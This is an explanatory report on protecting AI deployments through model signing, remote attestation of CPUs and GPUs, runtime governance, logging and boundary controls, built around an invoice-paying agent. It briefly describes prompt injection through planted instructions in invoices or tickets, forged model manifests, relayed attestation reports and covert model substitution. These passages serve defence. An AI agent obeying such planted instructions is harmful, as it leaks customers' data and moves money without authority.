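# Signing, attestation, runtime integrity, logging and boundary controls in AI deployment

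## The parts of an AI deployment and the five controls that protect it

An AI deployment is the set of machines, programs and files that turns a trained model into a working service. Someone who sends a question to a chatbot has to trust that the advertised model wrote the reply and that nobody else read the question. Companies that serve models use five technical controls to replace some of that trust with checks: signatures on files, remote attestation of machines, integrity checks on running software, tamper-evident logs, and limits on what enters and leaves the system. All five come from ordinary computer security. AI adds a huge file of numbers that nobody can inspect by reading, and the agent, a program in which a language model chooses each next step and carries it out.

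### The stack, from chip to payment

Suppose an inference provider, a company that runs models and sells their answers, rents its machines from a cloud host. It serves an open-weight model, so called because the developer lets anyone download the weights, the numbers that training produced. The model has 70 billion weights, which fill about 140 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each. One customer has connected the service to an agent that reads invoices and pays them.

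The layers between that agent and the silicon make up the deployment stack. The bottom layer has a central processor and several graphics processors (GPUs), and the GPUs do most of the arithmetic. For Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's open-weight model of this size, the chip maker NVIDIA lists a minimum of 138 GB of GPU memory at 16 bits and recommends 180 GB. Besides the weights, the server must store intermediate results, called the key-value cache, for every request in progress. Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* points out that at production loads this cache can take up more memory than the weights. The cache is also sensitive, and *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for private model serving, cites work in which researchers reconstructed users' prompts from it. A common data-centre GPU has 80 GB of memory, so the provider has to split the model over at least two, and private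 data then travels between them.

The next layer is firmware, the low-level code that starts the chips, and above it is the operating system. A rented machine has two operating systems, the host's and the provider's. The host's runs with a hypervisor, which divides one physical computer into several virtual ones, and the provider's runs inside its own virtual machine. There the provider runs a container, a package that holds a program and the libraries it needs. The program is an inference server such as vLLM, which loads the model files and produces the answers. Besides the weights, those files include small ones that set how the server splits text into pieces and formats a conversation for the model. Anyone who edits these small files can change the model's behaviour without changing the weights.

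A gateway stands in front of all this, checks who is calling and routes each request to a free machine. The agent's tools are the top layer. A model only produces text, but when that text is a tool call, such as "pay this supplier 4,000 euros", the agent's program sends it to the payment service with a credential. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) stresses that every such call carries real access rights. A mistaken call can therefore move money, which is more serious than a wrong answer from a chatbot.

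### Who might cheat or fail

An outside attacker starts with no legitimate access but can tamper with the model files before the provider downloads them, steal a key, or put instructions in an invoice for the agent to read. An insider at the provider or the cloud host already has the keys and the administrator's account. The cloud host itself is a separate threat because it runs the hypervisor. The AI company Cohere writes in its *Security Model* for an encrypted model service that, without special hardware, the infrastructure provider can read anything in the host's memory.

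The inference provider itself has a commercial reason to cheat. By NVIDIA's figures, the same model needs at least 69 GB of memory at 8 bits per weight, exactly half of what it needs at 16 bits. A provider can therefore halve its memory use by advertising the 16-bit model and quietly serving the 8-bit one, and the customer sees only text that looks much the same. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) notes that a model card, the usual document describing a model, gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one it describes.

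Unlike the other parts, the agent can do harm even when everyone involved is honest, for example by misreading an invoice. It may also follow instructions planted in an invoice. In a scenario from *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026), a customer service agent opens a support ticket containing planted instructions and discloses account data. The agent has permission both to open tickets and to answer queries.

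Each of these parties wants protection from some of the others. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes three parties: a model owner who wants to keep the weights secret, a data owner who wants to keep prompts and answers secret, and a service provider who wants to assure both that it cannot see their secrets. With an open-weight model, the model owner's need for secrecy mostly disappears because anyone can get the weights. The customer still wants to know that the weights are the right ones and that its invoices stay private.

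### The basic terms

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of data. Changing one bit of the input produces a completely different hash, according to a definition collected by NIST, the US standards agency. Flipping any of the roughly 1.1 trillion bits in the example's weights therefore changes the hash. NIST also requires approved hash functions to be collision-resistant, which means that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash, so an attacker cannot feasibly build a harmful model with the same hash as a good one.

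A hash shows that two files are the same, but not where they came from. A signature also shows the origin. The holder of a private key computes the signature from the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

A measurement is a hash of software or configuration that a machine takes before the software runs and stores where that software cannot rewrite it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), the reference document on this subject from the internet's main standards body, describes a computer that starts in stages. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader and then starts it; the bootloader measures the core of the operating system and then starts that. A tampered operating system therefore starts only after its measurement has been stored, and it cannot change that measurement. Another party can compare the measurements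 with reference values, the ones to expect if the approved software is running.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a machine, built so that even the machine's operator cannot read or change its memory. The processor encrypts that memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that debugging features are off inside the TEE and that it can produce signed proof of the code it runs. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry body, defines a TEE as giving "a level of assurance" about the integrity and secrecy of data and the integrity of code. That assurance is not complete, and Cohere's list of remaining risks includes attacks that infer secrets from timing or power use. For a model of 70 billion parameters, the protection has to cover the GPUs too. *OpenPcc* connects a protected Intel processor to a protected NVIDIA GPU over an encrypted link, but tests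 this with a model of 8 billion parameters. Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not analyze the connections between multiple GPUs, which the example's model needs.

A measurement covers the compiled program that machines run, not the source code that people read. A reproducible build lets people check that the program was compiled from that source. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if any party with the same source, build environment and instructions can recreate the output bit for bit. This matters most when the parties distrust each other. If only the provider compiles the program that handles the invoices, the customer cannot tell whether the provider added a line that copies them, even if the published source contains no such line. With a reproducible build, the customer or an auditor it trusts can compile the program again and compare the hashes.

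The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct and not malicious for a guarantee to hold. Cohere's published list consists of the processor and GPU with their firmware, Intel's attestation service, the build pipeline, the container images and the customer's own computer. Much of the software on that list is open to inspection, but some of the vendors' firmware is closed source. The customer does not have to trust Cohere as an operator, the cloud provider, the network or the software that schedules the machines.

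### Five controls, five questions

| Control | Question | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | Who released these bytes? | The provider checks the developer's signature on the 140 GB it downloaded |
| Remote attestation | What did that machine load? | The customer's software checks the distant machine before sending it an invoice |
| Runtime integrity | Is it still that? | The provider looks for changes to the server or the weights since they started |
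| Logging | What happened? | Both sides reconstruct how a disputed payment came about |
| Boundary controls | What can get in or out? | The agent can reach the payment service, with a credential that works only for known suppliers |

In remote attestation, a machine uses a key held in its hardware to prove to a remote party which measurements it holds. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a bank whose systems do not interact with another system until they have verified that it is in a good state. The proof must also show freshness, meaning that the machine made it for the current request. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could replay an old proof from a machine that was in a good state at the time.

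Even fresh proof may describe only how the machine started. If an attacker breaks into the inference server an hour later, the start-up measurements do not change, so they will not reveal the break-in. Runtime integrity means that software and model files stay as they were when checked, for as long as they are running. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), a proposal for supervising agents on supercomputers, notes that attestation has traditionally covered the state of the platform, and cites earlier researchers who wanted it to cover how software behaves while it runs.

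The word "attestation" causes confusion because people who work on software supply chains use it differently. To them, a "software attestation" is a signed record of how, from what and by whom a file was made. This report calls that record a provenance statement. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a widely used supply-chain framework, warns readers not to confuse it with remote attestation. It also explains the advantage of a provenance statement over a bare signature. A signature on the container shows the customer that a certain key approved it, but the two sides must agree separately on the reasons for approval. A provenance statement can also list the build command and every component used. Neither shows whether any machine is running the container. Remote attestation does, but it provides a fingerprint without the container's history, so a careful customer wants both remote attestation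 and a provenance statement.

*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) uses "attestation" for a signed log of decisions about agents' actions, and *Attestation is All You Need* uses it for evidence that an agent's behaviour fits its assigned job. In this report, the first is logging and the second is monitoring. A related tool is the transparency log, a public, append-only record in which outsiders can detect a deleted or altered entry. A provider can use one to publish the fingerprints of every piece of software it runs.

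### Runtime governance, and against whom

Runtime governance means the rules that apply to an AI system while it operates, covering what it may do, who may use it, what is recorded and how to stop it. Agents need rules at this stage because, as Kaptein and colleagues point out, the same agent with the same task may take different steps on each run, so nobody can approve its exact behaviour in advance. Harm may also come from a sequence of actions that are harmless on their own, such as reading a database and sending an email. If the agent emails an outsider just after reading confidential records, the email may be a leak. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) gives a governance layer for robots several jobs, including checking actions against policy, interrupting them, asking a human for approval and keeping an audit trail. These jobs would suit the invoice agent equally well.

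*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) distinguishes governance objectives from the technical controls, runtime guardrails and assurance evidence that support them. In the invoice example, the governance objective might be that a named person is accountable for every large payment. A credential with a spending limit is a technical control that serves this objective. A program that holds any payment above 1,000 euros until someone approves it is a runtime guardrail, which intervenes while the agent acts. The log of approvals is assurance evidence. Such controls need places in the agent's software where they can intervene. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges that its scheme works fully only if the software running the agent exposes seven points of control, and that the scheme cannot force the software to do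 so.

How much protection each of these mechanisms gives depends on which party the customer distrusts. The 1,000-euro hold, for example, works well against a confused or hijacked agent, even on an ordinary server with no TEE or attestation, provided the agent has no access to that server. It gives very little protection against the server's administrator, who can switch it off.

Logs have the same weakness. According to Oswal and Cadeddu, a record that the operator writes, stores and displays is good enough for debugging but inadequate for a dispute to which the operator is a party. They acknowledge that with their own product, someone with access to both the database and the signing keys could alter the records and sign them again, and only a person who had kept an earlier copy could prove it.

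A TEE is strong against the cloud host and the provider's staff, where the hold is weak, but it moves trust to whoever vouches for the hardware. This is *OpenPcc*'s main objection to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the service behind the iPhone's cloud AI features. Apple runs the service and is also the root of trust for the chips, so a user who distrusts Apple has no one else to vouch for the hardware. A TEE also does not protect against a hijacked agent. As Otsuka and colleagues put it, the hardware will faithfully execute the corrupted agent, since it guarantees that the code is the code someone loaded but does not check what the agent does.

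Different kinds of evidence show different things about how well the controls work. Formal analysis can prove that a protocol has a property under stated assumptions, though a product may not follow the protocol. Laboratory tests measure how much a control slows a system and whether a given attack works on a given chip. Auditors find mistakes in how real services were built, at least in the parts they get to see. Counts of public repositories show how many developers sign their models, but not whether anyone checks the signatures. Incidents show what attackers and agents got past, but only in cases that someone noticed and disclosed.

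## What a signature on model files proves

Before the provider in the example can serve a model, it must download 140 GB of files and decide whether to trust them. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the AI working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), explains in OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026) that nobody can tell from the weights whether a model is malicious, and that users find out only when they run it. The name on the download page is also weak evidence. Several accounts on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, offer Llama models, and according to Maruseac some belong to security researchers who uploaded malicious copies to demonstrate the risk.

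*Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) points out that a published hash cannot show whether the bytes were ever the right ones. With a signature, the provider can check that a party it already trusts signed the files, wherever it downloaded them from.

### From a folder of files to one signature

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format for signing models. Signing takes five steps:

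1. The signing tool hashes every file in the model's folder, usually with SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. It can also cut large files into pieces and hash each piece.
2. It lists every file's path and hash in a manifest and computes a single root hash from the list.
3. It puts the manifest into a statement in the in-toto format, a standard layout for claims about software. A statement has a subject, here the root hash, and a predicate, which here contains the list of files.
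4. It signs the statement and puts the statement and signature into one envelope. Only these few kilobytes go through the signing algorithm, so the size of the model affects the hashing but not the signing.
5. It stores the envelope in a Sigstore bundle, a file that also holds material for checking the signature, such as a certificate. Sigstore is an open-source signing project, but its bundle format also works with keys from elsewhere.

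The bundle is a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that if each file were signed separately, someone could combine the weights from one release with the tokenizer file from another, and every signature would still be valid.

To verify the model, the provider's software checks the signature and the signer's identity, hashes the files on its own disk and compares the hashes with the signed list. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), requires every file to match, though a user who needs only some of the files can check just those. Signing works with default settings, but Sigstore's *model_signing*, the documentation for OpenSSF's tool, explains that verification has no sensible defaults, so the user has to supply the expected key,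 certificate or identity.

### A manifest for the example

Suppose the developer splits the weights into seven 20 GB files, which is about the file size Hugging Face recommends, according to Red Hat. Three small files bring the manifest to ten entries, whose hashes take up 320 bytes in total. The hashes in this table are invented and shortened to four characters, and changed values are in bold.

| File | Size | Signed hash | After a change to weights-3 | After a change to the chat template |
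|---|---|---|---|---|
| weights-1 | 20 GB | 5c1e | 5c1e | 5c1e |
| weights-2 | 20 GB | 90ab | 90ab | 90ab |
| weights-3 | 20 GB | a07f | **3be2** | a07f |
| weights-4 to weights-7 | 80 GB | four hashes | same | same |
| config.json (the model's dimensions) | 1 KB | d418 | d418 | d418 |
| tokenizer.json (how to split text) | 9 MB | 27f6 | 27f6 | 27f6 |
| chat_template.jinja (how to lay out a conversation) | 4 KB | b95d | b95d | **6e03** |
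| Root hash | | e4d9 | **71b0** | **0c5a** |

Suppose an attacker changes one number in weights-3 on the download site. The developer's signature on the manifest is still valid because the manifest hasn't changed, but verification fails because the provider computes the hash of weights-3 as 3be2 instead of a07f. If the attacker writes 3be2 into the manifest, the developer's signature is no longer valid. The attacker's remaining option is to sign the new manifest with their own key. The hashes then match and the signature is mathematically valid, so the provider can detect the forgery only by checking who signed the manifest. A provider that accepts any valid signature, rather than requiring the developer's, will load the altered model.

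Google (2023) argued that signatures would expose attacks like PoisonGPT, in which researchers altered an open model and uploaded it under a name almost identical to the real developer's. In Google's view, such a model would either fail verification or have a signature that could be traced to the attacker. Tracing the signature is less useful if the attacker signed with a throwaway e-mail account.

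Adding a hidden instruction to the chat template would make verification fail, just as editing the weights would, even though it would change only a few bytes in 140 GB. In a similar test, Red Hat deleted config.json from a small IBM model after signing, and the tool reported a mismatch.

The check also fails after an honest edit. If the provider fixes a mistake in the chat template, the developer's signature no longer matches the folder. CoSAI says whoever changes a model should sign the new version. Leaving the template out of the check would also avoid the failure, but it would let the attacker's hidden instruction pass. The tool allows signers to skip files, and Sigstore's own example skips the README. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.1.0 records which files the signer skipped and can skip them again at verification.

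### Whose key it is, and what a thief gains

| Key option | What the verifier must know beforehand | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key pair | The developer's public key | The power to sign as the developer until every verifier drops the key |
| Company certificate chain | The company's root certificate | The same power, until verifiers learn that the company has revoked the certificate |
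| Sigstore's short-lived certificate | The signer's login identity and login provider, plus Sigstore's own root of trust | The power to sign as the developer while the thief controls the account, with each signature in a public log |

With a plain key pair, the verifier has to get the public key separately from the model, because an attacker would supply a matching key with a tampered model. Josefsson (2026) argues on the oss-security mailing list that the older PGP system at least included an attempt to solve this problem, while newer signing tools may no longer include one.

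The theft of a signing key is hard to repair because a plain key has no expiry date, so the developer must persuade everyone who trusts the key to stop. Genuine signatures also become doubtful because they don't prove that the developer made them before the theft. Since version 1.1.0, the tool can sign with a key kept inside a security device. This makes the key harder to copy, but an intruder who can send requests to the device can still get signatures from it.

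A certificate chain makes keys easier to replace. The company uses a closely guarded root key to certify its everyday signing key, and verifiers need only the root certificate. If someone steals the signing key, the company can certify a new one and revoke the old certificate. But revocation protects only verifiers who check for it. The sample commands from Maruseac and colleagues and in NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* include a certificate and a signature but no list of revoked certificates.

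NVIDIA also instructs users to fetch its certificate from the web service that hosts its model catalogue. An attacker who controlled that service could replace the model, signature and certificate together. A user who had kept the certificate from an earlier visit would notice the change, but a first-time user would have nothing to compare it with.

Sigstore, which OpenSSF recommends, avoids long-lived signing keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the process for a training job. The job, or a human developer, first logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub and receives a login token. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. According to Sigstore's security documentation, the certificate contains both the identity and the provider that vouched for it. The tool then signs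 the manifest and records the signature and certificate in Sigstore's public transparency log. The log entry has a timestamp, so verifiers can still accept the signature after the certificate expires.

The verifier now needs a name instead of a key. IBM's *Signature verification*, for its Granite models, tells users to expect a particular IBM e-mail address that IBM's own login service has vouched for. Verification should fail if a different login provider vouched for the same address. Users still have to learn the right address from somewhere, so Josefsson's problem is smaller but remains. They also have to trust Sigstore, whose root of trust rests with five keyholders from different companies and universities.

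A thief who takes over the developer's login account or automated signing job can obtain genuine certificates. The developer can detect this by watching the log for signatures it did not make, as Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) recommends, but the log does not stop anyone from signing. The thief's signatures still carry the right identity after the developer recovers the account, so verifiers need a list of models to refuse.

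Short certificate lifetimes also depend on correct software. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* reports a flaw in Sigstore that let an attacker with a single stolen login token gain permanent signing access.

None of the three options helps if an attacker tampers with the files before they are signed. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, the attackers inserted malicious code into the company's build process, and the company then signed the result itself. CoSAI mistakenly cites this attack as an example of leaked signing keys.

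### What provenance statements and bills of materials add

CoSAI wants developers to sign claims besides the list of hashes, such as which process and inputs produced a model or what it scored on a benchmark.

Under the supply-chain framework SLSA, a provenance statement is meant to let users check that a file was built as expected and let others try to rebuild it. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes software package sites that sign whatever their users upload, so a release uploaded with a stolen token gets the same signature as a genuine one. A provenance statement names the source repository, the exact version of the source and the build workflow. If the attacker built the release on a laptop, it would have no such statement from the project's real workflow. But if the attacker has compromised the workflow itself, the statement will look normal.

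Provenance is especially useful for models because people keep modifying them. If the provider converts the example's model to 8 bits, every weight file changes and the developer's signature no longer applies. The provider could sign the new files and add a provenance statement that lists the original's root hash as the input. The customer would have a signed account of the conversion but would have to trust the provider that it was true.

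A bill of materials for a model is an inventory of its components, training datasets, base models and software dependencies, according to ralphbean's *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a proposal on the signing tool's discussion page. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, points out that the two main formats for these inventories include no cryptographic verification. Someone therefore has to sign the inventory too. Maruseac explains that when a dataset turns out to be too old, people can search all these records to find every model trained on it.

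In *AI-BOM at Admission*, Mikhalev (2026) set up a cluster (a group of machines that runs containers under common management) to read a model's bill of materials before starting it. The cluster rejected a correctly signed model because of its licence, a decision that the signature alone could not have supported.

The project deliberately keeps these documents outside the model signature. ralphbean argues that people should be able to add documents later, such as a security scan, without breaking the original signature. But someone can also delete a provenance statement and the model will still verify, so a provider that relies on provenance needs a rule that rejects models without a provenance statement.

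### Where someone checks the signature

The download site may make the first check by verifying a model when the developer uploads it, and then show a badge. Users who rely on the badge are trusting the site. They can avoid this by checking the signature themselves after downloading, using a signer's key or identity that they learned from somewhere else. CoSAI's claim that signing has "completely eliminated" the risk of a malicious site altering the model is true only for users who do this.

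Checking a model's signature only at download does not protect against later changes to its files. Suppose the provider verifies the model on Monday and copies it to a shared disk. On Thursday an insider edits the chat template there, and on Friday the inference server restarts and loads the edited file. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) recommends checking again when someone selects a model for deployment or uses it to build another model, which a build pipeline can do automatically.

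The cluster can also check at admission, the stage just before it starts a container. Red Hat's *Release Notes* announce a component for validating models in its cluster software. securesign's *Model Transparency*, a variant of the OpenSSF tool, can sign a model packed as a container image and check whether local files match that image.

CoSAI's ideal is to check the signature immediately before the software reads the model from disk into memory, which would catch Thursday's edit. Maruseac wants machine-learning frameworks such as PyTorch to do this automatically and to stop if the check fails. In July 2026 he said this might come in the future. For now, he said, some users verify the model once, move it to storage that nobody can alter, and then trust the storage.

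The checking software can be wrong too. In version 1.0 of the tool, the command-line program could report success after verification failed, so an automated pipeline that relied on its result could have deployed a tampered model. Sigstore fixed this in version 1.0.1.

### Who signs, and the current version

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. One catalogue page with a "Signed" badge offers a 131 GB version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Users verify these models with NVIDIA's certificate, so the signature shows that NVIDIA published the files, but not that they match what Meta released.

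NVIDIA signs models just before publication. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, ideally at the end of training, because an insider could alter the model between training and publication. It also sees value in signing again at publication.

Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets, has built signing into its upload software, and its servers verify the signatures. OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) lists IBM and Cohere as new adopters. IBM still describes its signatures as experimental and warns that the feature may change in ways that break existing uses.

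The signed statements identify their format as version 1.0. Version 1.1.1 of the tool came out in October 2025, and in July 2026 Maruseac said 1.2 would follow soon. He also described plans for a version 2 that would keep a model's signature, provenance and test results in a single file. The working group had not settled the layout. One proposal puts each signed claim on its own line, but then someone could remove a claim by deleting its line.

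### Safety, honesty and the running model

A harmful model can have a valid signature. CoSAI says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* discusses attackers who hide malicious changes in less important layers of a model without noticeably reducing its accuracy. Checking the signature can detect such changes only if they were made after signing, because the developer signs any earlier changes along with the rest of the model.

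Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training jobs by tampering with a checkpoint, a saved intermediate state from which training resumes. A signature on the finished model would have verified normally. Google (2025) states that signing lets users trust the model only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy.

A developer can also lie by signing a false benchmark score. CoSAI's remedy is to trust that signer less afterwards. The signature makes it hard for the signer to deny having made the claim, which is useful in a dispute, but only after someone has relied on the false score. An old signature also stays valid after the developer finds a serious flaw and releases a better version, so a download site could keep offering the flawed one.

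For the customer with the invoices, the biggest gap is that a signature on the model files doesn't prove which model the service runs. Sharif notes that Sigstore signs model files at rest and does not cover the answers a model produces. A provider that has verified all ten hashes of the 16-bit model can still serve the 8-bit one without telling the customer, who has no files to hash.

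## What remote attestation proves about a machine running a model

Remote attestation gives the customer with the invoices evidence of what the provider's machine started, which a signature on stored files cannot do.

Homomorphic encryption could in principle keep the invoices secret through cryptography alone, because it lets a server compute on data it cannot decrypt. But *OpenPcc* cites a system that produces only about 0.2 tokens (pieces of words) per second this way, so a 300-token reply would take 25 minutes. Companies that want private AI at normal speed therefore rely on trusted execution environments, and attestation shows the customer that one is in use.

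### One attestation, step by step

*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) summarises how the RATS architecture of Birkholz and colleagues divides attestation into roles. The attester, which is the machine under examination, produces the evidence. The verifier judges the evidence, and the relying party uses that judgement to decide whether to deal with the machine. Usually the chip maker supplies the certificates and the software's developer supplies the reference values.

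In the example, the attester is the provider's virtual machine and the relying party is the customer's invoice software. The verifier could be an outside service or a program on the customer's computer. If the provider ran the verifier, the customer would again have to take the provider's word.

Suppose the machine has an Intel processor with TDX, Intel's technology for protected virtual machines. AMD's equivalent is SEV-SNP. One attestation then runs as follows:

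1. **Measured boot.** When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes its initial memory and stores the result. Software that starts later adds its own hashes to registers that accept additions but no deletions.
2. **Challenge.** The customer's software connects and sends a random number.
3. **Signed report.** The virtual machine asks the processor for a report containing the measurements and a few bytes of the virtual machine's choosing. As Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, explain, the processor first adds an authentication code to the report. A small trusted Intel program on the same machine checks this code and then signs the report for outsiders.
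4. **Certificates.** The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the signing key up to Intel's root certificate. It also checks whether Intel has revoked any of them and whether the processor's firmware is recent enough.
5. **Comparison.** The verifier compares the measurements with the reference values.
6. **Decision.** The customer's software receives the result and either sends the invoice or disconnects.

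The certificates show that a genuine Intel processor produced the report, but not who owns the processor. They also don't show who can physically tamper with it, and physical attacks are a separate weakness.

The inference server needs an extra step because it arrives in a container after the virtual machine has started. Imamura describes how Confidential Containers, a system for running containers inside protected virtual machines, handles this. The host gives the virtual machine a policy listing the hashes of the permitted containers, and writes the policy's own hash into a register at launch. A program inside the virtual machine checks that the policy matches the hash in the register and starts only the containers on the list. A dishonest host can supply a different policy, but the attestation report will then contain a different hash.

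| Part of the report | Intel's name | AMD's name | What the check catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | MRTD | MEASUREMENT | An altered virtual machine image |
| Policy hash | MR_CONFIG_ID | HOST_DATA | A different inference server |
| Free field | REPORTDATA | REPORT_DATA | An old report, or one from another machine |

### The random number and the channel key

The free field in an attestation report holds 64 bytes on both Intel and AMD processors, enough for a 32-byte random number from the customer and a 32-byte hash of the public key that protects the connection, or for a single hash of both. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, use this technique in AEGIS, a gateway that passes agents' requests to model companies without letting the gateway's operator read them.

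Without the random number, the operator could replay old reports. The channel key alone makes this harder, because the operator would also need the matching private key from the virtual machine that produced the report. But someone who stole that key could keep using the old report until verifiers stopped accepting its measurements or certificates.

If the attestation report leaves out the channel key, the operator can relay a report from another machine. The operator keeps one machine running that passes attestation, but connects the customer to an ordinary server. That server forwards the customer's random number to the attested machine and returns its report, which is genuine and fresh. The customer's encrypted connection still ends at the ordinary server, where the operator reads the invoices.

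With both values in the report, the customer's software can compare the reported key with the key its connection uses. If they match, only the measured virtual machine should be able to decrypt the traffic, although attackers can still divert connections in some attestation protocols. The host can still see the length and timing of each message, which Xie and colleagues list among the information their design leaks.

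The customer's software has to finish these checks before it sends anything private. According to Xie and colleagues, earlier attested gateways verified only after the client had sent its request. In AEGIS, a small program on the client's side holds the request back until the gateway passes the checks.

When a customer reaches a model through a gateway, they also need to know which machine's key they are checking. If the encrypted connection ends at the gateway, evidence from the model's machine alone will not protect the customer's data at the gateway. Phala's *Private Inference*, a product page from a company that sells attested model services, describes two attested connections, one from the client to the gateway and one from the gateway to the model's virtual machine. Each machine's report contains the key for its own connection.

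### Why the GPU needs its own evidence

The processor's attestation report can be valid even when the GPU is unprotected. Red Hat explains that a GPU is outside the processor's protected area and cannot read the memory there, so the virtual machine has to send data such as invoices out to the GPU. A GPU without its own protection would expose that data to the host.

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing in its Hopper GPUs and continued it in Blackwell. In May 2026 Red Hat described support in the next generation, Rubin, as still to come. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) examines the Hopper design in the H100. Each GPU has a unique identity key that NVIDIA burns into the chip, and it runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. But signed firmware can have known flaws, and anyone who controls the host can turn confidential mode off. The GPU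 therefore also produces a signed report of its firmware and security settings.

For this report, NVIDIA measures only the GPU's firmware and a selection of important registers, because hashing all of its memory and registers would be impractical. Much of the design is also closed. Gu and colleagues could inspect and modify only the kernel driver module, and had to piece together other parts from patents and presentations. Two of NVIDIA's own descriptions differ on which component of the chip produces the attestation report.

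NVIDIA runs three services for checking GPUs: one verifies reports, one supplies reference values and one checks whether a certificate is still valid. The certificate check matters because GPU certificates can last practically forever. In a sample result from Intel (2026), the GPU's certificate expires on 31 December 9999, so revocation is the only realistic way to end its validity.

### How the two sets of evidence are joined

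The customer needs to know that the verified GPU is attached to the verified virtual machine. In Intel's approach, called composite attestation, software in the virtual machine collects a report from the processor and one from each of up to eight GPUs, then sends them all to Intel's verification service in a single request. Intel checks the processor's report and forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA. It then includes NVIDIA's signed result in its own, so the customer receives one result covering all the chips.

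Sending the processor's and GPU's reports together does not by itself prove that the two chips work together. The GPU's driver runs inside the measured virtual machine and communicates with the GPU over an encrypted session, so an approved driver can tell which GPU it is using. As a further safeguard, the processor's report can cover the GPU evidence. Chantasantitam and colleagues do this by including the GPU's attestation result in the data that goes into the free field of the processor's report. If someone later substitutes a result from another GPU, it will not match the processor's report.

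Composite attestation makes the customer depend on both Intel and NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no result, and a long delay can make the random number expire. Intel also offers a local GPU verifier, which reaches a verdict itself instead of requesting one from NVIDIA's service. It still gets reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA, so NVIDIA still decides what counts as a good GPU.

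### How data crosses, and what remains in the clear

Before any invoice reaches the GPU, the driver and the GPU agree on secret keys. As Gu and colleagues describe it, the virtual machine encrypts the data and places it in a staging buffer, which is ordinary memory that both sides can reach. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it inside its own protected memory. Answers return the same way. The host can read the staging buffer, but the data there is encrypted.

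The H100 protects its memory with access controls rather than encryption. These controls block outsiders from the protected region, which can take up about 90% of the memory. NVIDIA considers it impractical for an attacker to open the chip package and probe the connections inside, and its threat model excludes that attack. The GPU must also erase its memory before another customer uses it, or the weights and invoices would still be there.

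*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a newer method that removes the staging buffer. The virtual machine accepts the GPU as a trusted device, and the hardware encrypts the link between them. The processor, the GPU and any switch between them must all support this.

The example's 16-bit model needs at least 138 GB of GPU memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur list modes for protecting several GPUs together on both Hopper and Blackwell, but as of May 2026, Red Hat's container software let a protected container use only one confidential GPU. Red Hat had tested the H100 and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, and neither has 138 GB. The 8-bit version needs 69 GB and would fit on either. A provider using this software would therefore have a legitimate technical reason to serve the 8-bit model, which makes it more important for the customer to ask which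 version it is getting.

### Releasing a key only to a machine that passes

The owner of secret weights can use attestation to decide whether to let a machine decrypt them, just as the customer used it to decide whether to send an invoice. Suppose the provider has trained the example's open model further on its own data and wants to hide the new weights from the cloud host. It encrypts them, stores them on the host's disks, and leaves the key with a key broker, a service that releases secrets to machines that pass attestation.

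In Red Hat's description, a small program inside the virtual machine contacts the broker when the machine starts, and the broker replies with a challenge. The program collects evidence from the processor and the GPU and sends it back. An attestation service checks the processor's evidence itself, passes the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA and issues a token containing the results. The program then requests the key. The broker checks the token against a final policy and either releases the key or returns an error.

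The virtual machine can now decrypt the weights. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a version in which the two sides attest to each other first, and the weights are readable only inside the protected memory. The same exchange can deliver other secrets, such as the invoice agent's payment credential, which a broker could hold so that only approved software could use it.

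A passing result can cover less than it appears to. The attestation service scores eight aspects of the machine, and scores from 2 to 31 count as positive. A score of 0 means the verifier makes no claim, according to the draft standard behind these scores. In Red Hat's sample result, the processor's overall status is positive even though five of the eight aspects, including the file system, score 0. Red Hat's list of reference values is also empty by default, so whoever fills it decides which machines receive the key.

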